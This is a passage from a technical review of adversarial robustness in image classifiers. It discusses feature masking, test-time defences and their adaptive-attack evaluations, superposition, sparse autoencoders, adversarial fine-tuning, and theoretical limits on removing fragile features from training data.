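AutoAttack is a better test, and they ran it on networks from RobustBench. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.72%. But one of AutoAttack's four attacks, run separately, gave a robust accuracy of only 60.21%. The full suite counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, so its accuracy can't be higher than that under the same settings. Unless the settings differed, the gain was at most 0.7 points. On a CIFAR-100 network, the reported gain was 0.2 points, from 31.08% to 31.29%.

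### Masking channels and retraining the last layer

A simpler edit is to mask, or switch off, individual units, which in a convolutional network are usually channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position in the image. Masking a channel works only if the fragile information is confined to that channel and the rest of the network still works without it. Masking $x_2$ in the two-feature example meets the first condition but not the second.

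Two well-known masking methods, channel-wise activation suppression and adversarial neural pruning, learn their masks during adversarial training. Any gain is therefore in addition to the effect of adversarial training, and doesn't show that masking can repair a standard network that is already trained. Channel-wise activation suppression uses a small extra classifier to guess each image's class, then chooses the mask based on that guess. An adaptive attack has to target the guess too, because a wrong one can suppress channels needed to recognize the correct class.

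Retraining only the last layer is more flexible, because it can give each activation a new weight instead of keeping or deleting it. If the representation in the two-feature example contains both inputs, adversarially retraining the last layer shifts the weight to $x_1$ and gives 90% robust accuracy. But if an earlier layer passes on only $x_2$, retraining the last layer can't help.

Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. Singh and colleagues' method sets the last layer by a formula, so a different last layer could score above their 4.35% with a standard representation. But the same formula gave about 43% with a PGD-trained network, which suggests that most of the robustness comes from the earlier layers.

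### How test-time defences failed

Other defences make a new correction for each image the network classifies, either by cleaning the image first or by adjusting the network's weights or activations. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of these defences with adaptive attacks and found that none improved significantly on a good network that makes no such corrections.

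The closest of the nine to feature removal was a method that corrects activations by closed-loop control. It is based on the assumption that an attack pushes a network's activations away from their usual pattern and that the error grows from layer to layer. The method uses either principal component analysis or a small autoencoder to learn a compressed description of each layer's normal activations. For each new image, it adds an offset to each layer's activations and adjusts the offsets until the activations fit these descriptions well.

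The method's developers reported 34.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Croce and colleagues measured 5.6%, compared with 0.0% for the underlying network. Classifying an image also took 59 times as long as with the underlying network alone.

Five of the nine defences used a network that was already robust. Four of them made the network less robust, and the fifth made no difference. One of the four, SODEF, seemed to improve a TRADES network because its developers had used AutoAttack to make images for the original network and then tried them on the defended one. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever its attack fails, which happens often against a robust network. The defended network was therefore tested mostly on clean images, and it scored 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues pushed every image as far as possible towards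 a mistake, it scored 52.2%, slightly below the original network's 53.9%. Singh and colleagues later found that SODEF and another of the nine also lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10, from 59.53% to 57.23% and 58.70% respectively.

The largest gain that survived retesting came from a defence that used a generative model to clean each image before classification. It raised a network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.0% to 33.7%, compared with the 69.71% originally reported for the defence. It took 176 times as long as ordinary classification and left the classifier's fragile features in place.

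### Features that share dimensions

Superposition could explain why fragile features are hard to remove. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share dimensions and interfere with each other.

For example, suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two, so the product of any two directions is −½. If the features have the values $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the network reads the third one as

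$$a_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2).$$

Lowering both $a_1$ and $a_2$ by δ raises this reading by δ, although the third feature has not changed. This rarely causes trouble on ordinary images, because most features are zero most of the time and the network can learn to ignore small readings. But an attacker can change many features at once so that their effects on the reading add up.

If n features are spread evenly over d dimensions, an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget for changing the features can move any one reading $\sqrt{n/d}$ times as far as without superposition. This factor is $\sqrt{3/2}$, or about 1.2, in the example, and would be about 1.4 for a ResNet-18 that reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. A single layer doesn't add much unless it stores far more features per dimension, but the effect could build up over many layers.

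On this account, a feature is fragile because it shares a dimension with other features, and the same feature could be robust in a dimension of its own. Deleting it would discard something useful, and the remaining features would still interfere with each other.

### Toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension. The paper left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since other explanations don't need superposition.

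Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so they varied the sparsity of the data to vary the amount of superposition. They then searched for small changes to the input that made the reconstruction as bad as possible. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

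Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared closely, the average interference was about half as large. Many of the adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

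Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy network to examine which features adversarial training discards. Of the 100 features, 30 were marked as robust and 70 as non-robust. The data-generating program multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest sparsity levels, a network with standard training kept all 100.

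The match is perfect partly because the set-up makes it easy. Elimadi set the attack budget at 10% of the average input length, which comes to roughly 1 with the published recipe. A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm it. Dropping one also adds little error, because the squared error from losing a robust feature is 900 times as large. The set-up also has no labels for the features to predict, so "non-robust" here just means small. Fragile features in photographs do help to predict the class, so dropping them hurts accuracy more.

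Elimadi's result suggests another explanation for part of what Gorton and Lewis found. If adversarial training removes fragile features because they are fragile, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect. In that case, the fall doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. The experiments that vary sparsity are better evidence that it did, but they change the data as well as the amount of superposition.

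### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification rather than reconstruction. In their toy task, the true class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true class. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) pointed almost exactly in the direction predicted from the interference between classes.

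They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, on CIFAR-10. A bottleneck before the last layer reduced the representation to between two and ten numbers. With two numbers, the directions for the ten classes overlapped heavily. Their average interference was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.12 for ten numbers.

Widening the bottleneck hardly helped against attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with a bottleneck of two numbers and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. As a share of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, robust accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The experiment is also the closest to a removal test in a real image classifier, and removing most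 of the overlap between classes did not make the network robust. Features in earlier layers could still have been in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

To study features without known labels, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

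$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $z_j$ is its strength and b is a constant. Training makes the sum match h closely while keeping most strengths at zero. Ideally, each direction then corresponds to one feature, even if the original network stored several features in the same dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately than standard ones, which suggests that adversarially trained networks contain less superposition. PGD also increased the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both measurements are indirect, because a network could be easier to reconstruct just because its activations are simpler, and an autoencoder may need more directions for any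 image unlike those it has learned from. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. It also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a layer stores, giving less weight to rare and weak ones. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this number by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared when the network had a quarter of its usual width. Across several architectures, adversarial training tended to add features to wide networks with easy tasks and remove them from narrow networks with hard tasks.

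The two results for ResNet-18 may be compatible, since ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10 for a network of the same size. But if a network can become more robust while storing more features, reducing superposition can't be the only way to make it robust.

### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives an editor finer control than masking a channel does. The editor can set the strength of one direction to zero, rebuild the activations from the others and pass them on to the next layer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used this method to weaken CLIP's response to misleading words visible in images. It suppressed 495 of 49,152 directions, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

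The evidence is weaker for imperceptible perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues inserted an existing autoencoder with 49,152 directions into CLIP, one layer at a time, without deliberately suppressing any direction. They used images that CLIP classified correctly before an attack of ℓ∞ 0.02 (about 5/255) and incorrectly afterwards. Inserting the autoencoder raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0% to 1% or 2% at the earlier layers tested and to 11% at layer 11, where it also reduced accuracy on the original images from 100% to 86%.

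The attack had been made for CLIP without the autoencoder, so an attack aimed at the combined network would probably work better. Stevinson and colleagues wanted to study the attack's effect rather than propose a defence, so they checked that the autoencoder preserved that effect, which it mostly did. To test removal, researchers would have to identify the fragile directions, suppress them and then run an adaptive attack on the modified model.

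Two other studies of sparse autoencoders measure different kinds of robustness. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) retrained only the last layer, using labels that were partly wrong. With 90% of the ImageNet-100 labels wrong, a classifier trained on an autoencoder's features had 45.9% accuracy, compared with 34.4% for one trained on the ordinary features. This shows resistance to wrong labels, but the images were not attacked. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted autoencoders into language models and found that attacks made for the original model rarely worked on the altered one, but it tested mainly such transferred attacks.

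### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning continues training a finished network for a short time on attacked images. Unlike the edits, it can change every layer and build up robust features while weakening fragile ones.

The two-feature example shows how it does both at once. With positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the average score for the correct class after the worst attack is

$$0.8w_1 + 0.1w_2 - 0.2(w_1 + w_2) = 0.6w_1 - 0.1w_2.$$

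At (0, 10), adding weight to $x_1$ or removing weight from $x_2$ raises this score. Fine-tuning therefore shifts weight towards the robust feature, even though the original classifier ignored it.

It takes more computation than an edit but much less than adversarial training from scratch. With seven attack steps, ten epochs take about 80 passes through the network per image. Singh and colleagues' edit takes one pass to collect the representations, plus a matrix calculation.

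Much of the recent work on adversarial fine-tuning concerns CLIP, because few groups can afford to retrain it. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image network on attacked Tiny-ImageNet images and tested it on 15 other data sets. Under 100 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ 1/255, one of the models it compared kept 53.27% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and an average of 35.35% on the other sets, so much of the robustness carried over to other kinds of images. These figures can't be compared with the 4.35% from Singh and colleagues, because their perturbation limit was eight times as large.

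*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning also makes CLIP much less accurate on clean images in general, but more accurate than the original on clean images from the fine-tuning data set, which the paper takes as a sign of overfitting. The paper instead proposes leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and altering each image at test time to counteract a possible attack. This is the same type of defence as the nine that Croce and colleagues examined, so it needs to be tested with the same kind of adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

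## What limits how far cleaning can go?

Three obstacles limit how far a data set can be cleaned. Fragile patterns carry information about the class, so removing them usually lowers accuracy. Some weaknesses lie in directions along which the training images don't vary, so the data contain nothing there to remove. Training also favours fragile patterns when they are plentiful, even if robust ones would be enough to classify every image. Training methods can avoid the second and third obstacles but not the loss of information, and researchers disagree about how much that loss must lower accuracy.

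### Fragile features carry information

Ilyas and colleagues studied this cost in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs x of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around the class mean, yμ. The covariance matrix Σ describes the shape of the cloud, which is the same for both classes. The most accurate classifier predicts

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\right).$$

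If the inputs are independent, each input's weight is its class mean divided by its variance. An input that barely varies within a class therefore gets a large weight, even if the two class means are close together.

As a made-up example, let the class means be ±(1, 0.1) and the variances 1 and 0.001. The weights are then (1, 100). The average score for the correct class is 11, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the score has the wrong sign for only 0.05% of inputs. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 in ℓ2 norm can lower the score by 0.2 × 100 = 20, which reverses nearly every answer.

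| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on clean data | (1, 100) | 99.95% | 0.3% |
| Second input deleted | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Second input turned down | (1, 1.08) | 86.6% | 79.2% |

Deleting the second input lowers clean accuracy by almost 16 points, and no other method could make the classifier much more robust than deletion does. An attacker allowed a perturbation of size 0.2 can always use 0.1 to cancel the difference between the classes in the second input, which leaves √(0.2² − 0.1²) ≈ 0.17 for the first. The classes then differ only in the first input, with means of ±0.83, so no classifier can be right more than 79.6% of the time under this attack.

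The last row of the table shows the kind of classifier that adversarial training produces in this model. Ilyas and colleagues proved that for small enough budgets it learns the true class means but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, for example, the classifier treats the variance of the second input as 0.11 instead of 0.001. It still uses a little of that input's information, so it does slightly better than deletion on both measures.

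The second input is fragile only because the attacker's budget is set in raw units rather than standard deviations. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first input but more than three standard deviations in the second. If the budget instead allowed a total change of 0.2 standard deviations, the most accurate classifier would still be 99.9% accurate under attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the norm used to limit the attacker.

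They also proved a general version of this claim. Suppose the attacker can make a change of any size but pays a price for it, set by a constant C. For d independent inputs with variances $\sigma_i^2$, the attack raises the loss of the fitted model by

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2 - d.$$

For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 2 and two inputs of variance 1, it is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is 36. The formula measures how exposed an input with little variance is. It doesn't contain the class means, so it can't show whether that input helps to tell the classes apart or how much accuracy would be lost by deleting it.

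### Must robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some data every classifier faces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, even with unlimited training examples. In its model, the input $x_1$ equals the label y with probability p, for example 95%. Many other inputs are barely related to the label, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If there are 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, each one has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but their average does so 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each one by 2η = 0.06 toward the other class gives them exactly the distribution they would have for that class.

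The theorem says that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Clean and robust accuracy trade off because some attacked inputs look just like natural ones from the other class. In 95% of the attacked data, $x_1$ points to the right class and the weak inputs point to the wrong one. The same combination occurs naturally in the 5% of clean data where $x_1$ is wrong, and a classifier can't label both correctly. Each point of clean accuracy below 100% therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

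Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits. When they used only inputs that correlate fairly well with the label, standard training produced a robust classifier. Adding less correlated inputs raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Selecting features thus gave robustness without adversarial training, which is the goal of cleaning. But a linear classifier's features are its inputs, and leaving out an input is much easier than removing a pattern that a deep network has learned.

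### Are real classes far enough apart?

The theorem depends on inputs that could belong to either class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs aren't like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class:

| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
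|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. The distance between any two remaining images of different classes is more than twice the usual limit on an attacker's changes, so an attacker who stays within that limit can't turn images of two different classes into the same image.

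They then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who can move an image by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. For the CIFAR-10 images they measured, r would be 0.106, or about 27 brightness steps. The data of Tsipras and colleagues don't satisfy this condition, because $x_1$ is sometimes wrong and the bell curves of the two classes overlap.

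However, the measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Two CIFAR-10 images are within 0.212 of each other only if all 3,072 of their values agree to within 54 brightness steps. Few pairs of photographs are that similar, whatever they show. With random labels, most differently labelled pairs would still be far apart, even though no classifier could predict the labels of new images. The distances therefore show only that a classifier could fit these particular images robustly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than all possible images, but consider close pairs too rare to matter on the test sets.

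Their experiments suggest that the difficulty is generalising to new images. An adversarially trained network kept about 93% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, but only 43.51% on test images. Its clean accuracy was 83.51%, compared with 93.81% for a standard network. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training to reduce overfitting, raised this network's clean accuracy to 85.20% but did not improve its accuracy under attack. For a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy at about 84.7%. For another TRADES network, trained on SVHN, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41% and clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, only 2.6 points below the best standard network, so part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on SVHN was due to the training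 method.

### A robust classifier may exist and still be out of reach

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) explain how a perfect robust classifier could exist without anyone being able to train it. In their artificial data, every input except the last is +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last input equals the label multiplied by a tiny number. A linear classifier that uses only this last input is always right on clean data. A classifier that applies the rule is always right both on clean data and under attack, but it has to learn the rule from examples.

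For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 robust inputs, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the labels of the others. Any training method therefore has an average robust accuracy of less than 51%. Deleting the last input to clean this data set would reduce accuracy from 100% to about chance, even though the remaining inputs determine every label.

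The rule in this example is completely random, which is the worst case, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the problem in photographs. They trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which lets a program prove that no attack up to a set size changes a given answer. For attacks with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.14, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer by about 5 percentage points. Longer training helped much less. The networks could also fit the training images robustly, so they had enough capacity for that data.

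Prach and Lampert then looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart to the tiny last input. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by variance as in Goh's analysis, and trained standard networks on subsets of these components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
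| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Directions that contain 2% of the variance are enough for 85% accuracy on clean images. The last 1,024 principal components vary too little for any classifier to use them robustly, but they predict the class far better than chance. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 components and everything after the first 512, a standard network reached 86% accuracy, while a robust one reached only 35% under attack.

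Removing the weak directions would lower accuracy by less than 85 points, because the stronger ones contain much of the same information. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 4.4 points for Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50, and by 2 to 12 points on Mouton and colleagues' medical images. Some fragile features aren't useful. Lau and colleagues regard the useless ones in their drone detectors as an unwanted by-product of training, so removing those shouldn't lower accuracy.

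Prach and Lampert point to human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had noted that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. Both views can be right if robust features are enough for human-level accuracy and only accuracy above that level depends on fragile ones. Cleaning would still make training harder, because it removes easy information without adding examples from which a network could learn the robust features.

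### Fragile features can protect training images

Removing fragile features could also make training data less private. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a trained network uses its gradients and outside images to reconstruct what members of a class look like. If the network recognises faces, the attack may produce an identifiable portrait of someone in the training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that networks are harder to invert when they rely more on fragile features.

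They first tested existing defences against inversion. For an undefended ResNet-152 trained on photographs of faces, a separate network recognised the right person in 88.2% of the reconstructions. The best of three defences that aim to limit the information a model holds about its training images reduced that share to 19.0%. But under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0005, the undefended network kept 89.9% accuracy, while the defended one's accuracy fell to zero. That budget is about an eighth of one brightness step, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary file would erase the change. The test is useful only as a sensitive measure of how fragile a network is.

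To test whether fragile features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues trained networks to rely on them deliberately. In each training step they took an image x with label y, chose another class y′ at random, and used PGD to find a perturbation δ towards y′. The network then minimised

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y').$$

The second term rewards the network for following the perturbation rather than the visible face, much as training on a relabelled adversarial data set does. In a test of ten networks, a randomly chosen half were trained with this term. It lowered the share of recognisable reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%.

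The random assignment makes this good evidence that fragile features protect against inversion. But the experiment made standard networks more fragile, so it doesn't measure how much privacy would fall if they were made more robust. Greater robustness could plausibly reduce privacy, because images rewritten through an adversarially trained network look like the right class to a person, while those rewritten through a standard network mostly don't. Someone cleaning a set of faces or medical scans would have to weigh robustness against this risk.

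### Directions the data don't use

An attacker can also exploit weights that training never touched. Suppose a linear model gives an input x the score $w^\top x$, and training minimises the average of a loss ℓ over n examples. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell'\left(y_i w^\top x_i\right) y_i x_i,$$

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a direction v is at right angles to every training input, then $v^\top \nabla L(w) = 0$. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of w that lies along v, and whatever random value it had at the start is still there at the end.

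For example, let $x_1$ equal the label and $x_2$ be zero in all the data. Suppose training sets the weight on $x_1$ to 1 but leaves the weight on $x_2$ at its starting value of 5. The classifier is always right on natural data, where its score is +1 or −1. An attacker who can change $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.2 each can move the score by 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 1.2, enough to reverse every answer. If the starting weight were 0.5, the attacker could move the score by only 0.3.

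Many small leftover weights can together have the same effect as a single large one. Suppose the training images leave 2,000 directions unused and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.05. The leftover part of w then has length 0.05 × √2000 ≈ 2.2, and an ℓ2 change of about 0.45 can move the score by 1. If the starting weights are ten times smaller, the attacker needs a change ten times larger for the same effect.

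*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extended this argument to two-layer networks whose units output zero when their input is negative. If the data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input, standard training leaves the network very sensitive to changes perpendicular to that subspace, and small ℓ2 changes in those directions can reverse its answer. The paper also showed that the network becomes more robust to such changes with smaller starting weights or with ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and so shrinks even those that the data don't affect.

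Photographs don't fit the assumption exactly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 values per image, so its images probably vary at least slightly in every direction. But in a linear model with squared loss, training corrects a weight at a speed proportional to the variance along its direction. The last 1,024 components in Prach and Lampert's experiment have, on average, about 0.06% of the variance of a typical direction, so correcting a weight there would take over a thousand times as long. In practice, much of the weight's starting value could survive training.

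An attack that exploits leftover weights is an adversarial bug, and it should rarely transfer between networks, because networks with different random starting weights have different leftover weights. Crawford and colleagues classified almost no ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 as bugs at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so leftover weights are unlikely to explain most attacks at that limit.

Cleaning can't repair these weaknesses, and some kinds of cleaning could create more of them. Deleting a pattern from every image leaves a direction in which the images no longer vary, so training stops correcting the weights there. Scrambling the pattern is safer in principle, because if $x_2$ varies at random, independently of the label, any weight on it adds errors and training gradually reduces that weight. The robustified images work this way, since whatever the rewriting leaves unchanged comes from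 an unrelated photograph. Deletion doesn't always create a weakness. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, the retrained network became almost insensitive to them, which may have been due to small starting weights or regularisation.

Adversarial training corrects leftover weights directly. The attack moves each training input along the weight vector w, including the unused part of w, which is at right angles to the original inputs. The moved inputs have a component along that part, so the gradient shrinks it.

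### Training prefers plentiful patterns

A network can end up fragile even if robust features alone would classify everything correctly. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss function produces an accurate, fragile one.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analysed why training prefers fragile features. They model an image as a set of patches. A few contain a strong pattern that identifies the class, such as a cat's ears. Many more contain a faint pattern that also identifies the class but looks like noise to a person. The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch. They proved that standard training on such images mainly teaches the network the faint patterns, which an attacker can replace with those of another class.

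A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. In their network, a filter's weak response to a patch contributes to the score in proportion to its cube. Early in training, the filter's weight a on a pattern therefore grows roughly as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = S a^2, \qquad S = \sum_{\text{patches}} (\text{strength})^3.$$

Suppose one patch contains a strong pattern of strength 2 and 63 patches contain a faint one of strength 1. Then S is 8 for the strong pattern and 63 for the faint one. If both weights start at the same small value, the weight on the faint pattern rises sharply before the weight on the strong one has grown by more than 15%. The network can then classify the training images, the loss becomes almost flat, and further training does little to increase the weight on the strong pattern.

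During adversarial training, the attack cancels or replaces the faint pattern in every patch, but the strong pattern is still recognisable after the largest allowed change. Li and Li proved that in their model this training suppresses the learning of fragile features and strengthens the learning of robust ones. They report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The same calculation suggests that cleaning has to be thorough. Removing the faint pattern from 50 of the 63 patches would leave S at 13, still above 8, so the network would still learn the faint pattern first. Halving the pattern's strength in every patch would lower S to 63/8, or about 7.9, just below 8, because S depends on the cube of the strength. Fading a pattern everywhere could therefore do more than deleting most of its occurrences. Li and Li give each pattern its own patches, but in real images robust and fragile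 features may share pixels.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied a case where it is harder to say what cleaning should remove. Their data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. They proved that gradient training leads two-layer networks to solutions that classify new inputs well but are vulnerable to small ℓ2 changes in those inputs, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

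A linear classifier illustrates how this can happen. In this example, the data has 100 clusters with centres at right angles, each at distance 1 from the origin. The classifier's weights are the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label, so it is right at every centre, with a score of +1 or −1. But the weights have a length of √100 = 10, so an ℓ2 change of 0.1 can bring the score to zero. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would withstand changes of up to 0.7. The fragility comes from adding all the centres together, though each is a robust pattern on its own and deleting it would delete the cluster.

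Both proofs show that standard training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Li and Li consider the cluster assumption synthetic and their own patches closer to real images, but neither proof shows that deep networks trained on photographs fail for the same reason.

### Which limits lie in the data?

The limit set by lost information comes from the data, so it applies to adversarial training as well as cleaning. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that cleaning hasn't reached this limit yet. Training on the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by about five points more than adversarial training did, and it gave much less robustness. A better cleaning procedure could in principle recover those points. Correcting wrong labels, another fault in the data, needn't involve a trade-off, because wrong labels carry no useful information about the class.

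Leftover weights and the bias towards plentiful patterns are limits that come from the training method, while superposition comes from how the network represents features. Smaller starting weights and regularisation reduce leftover weights even if the data has not been cleaned. Cleaning can influence which patterns a network learns by changing how common and how strong they are. But it has to weaken every fragile pattern that the next network might learn, and fragile features returned even after Ilyas and colleagues' procedure had rewritten every image. Standard training therefore needs a much cleaner data set than a modified training method would.
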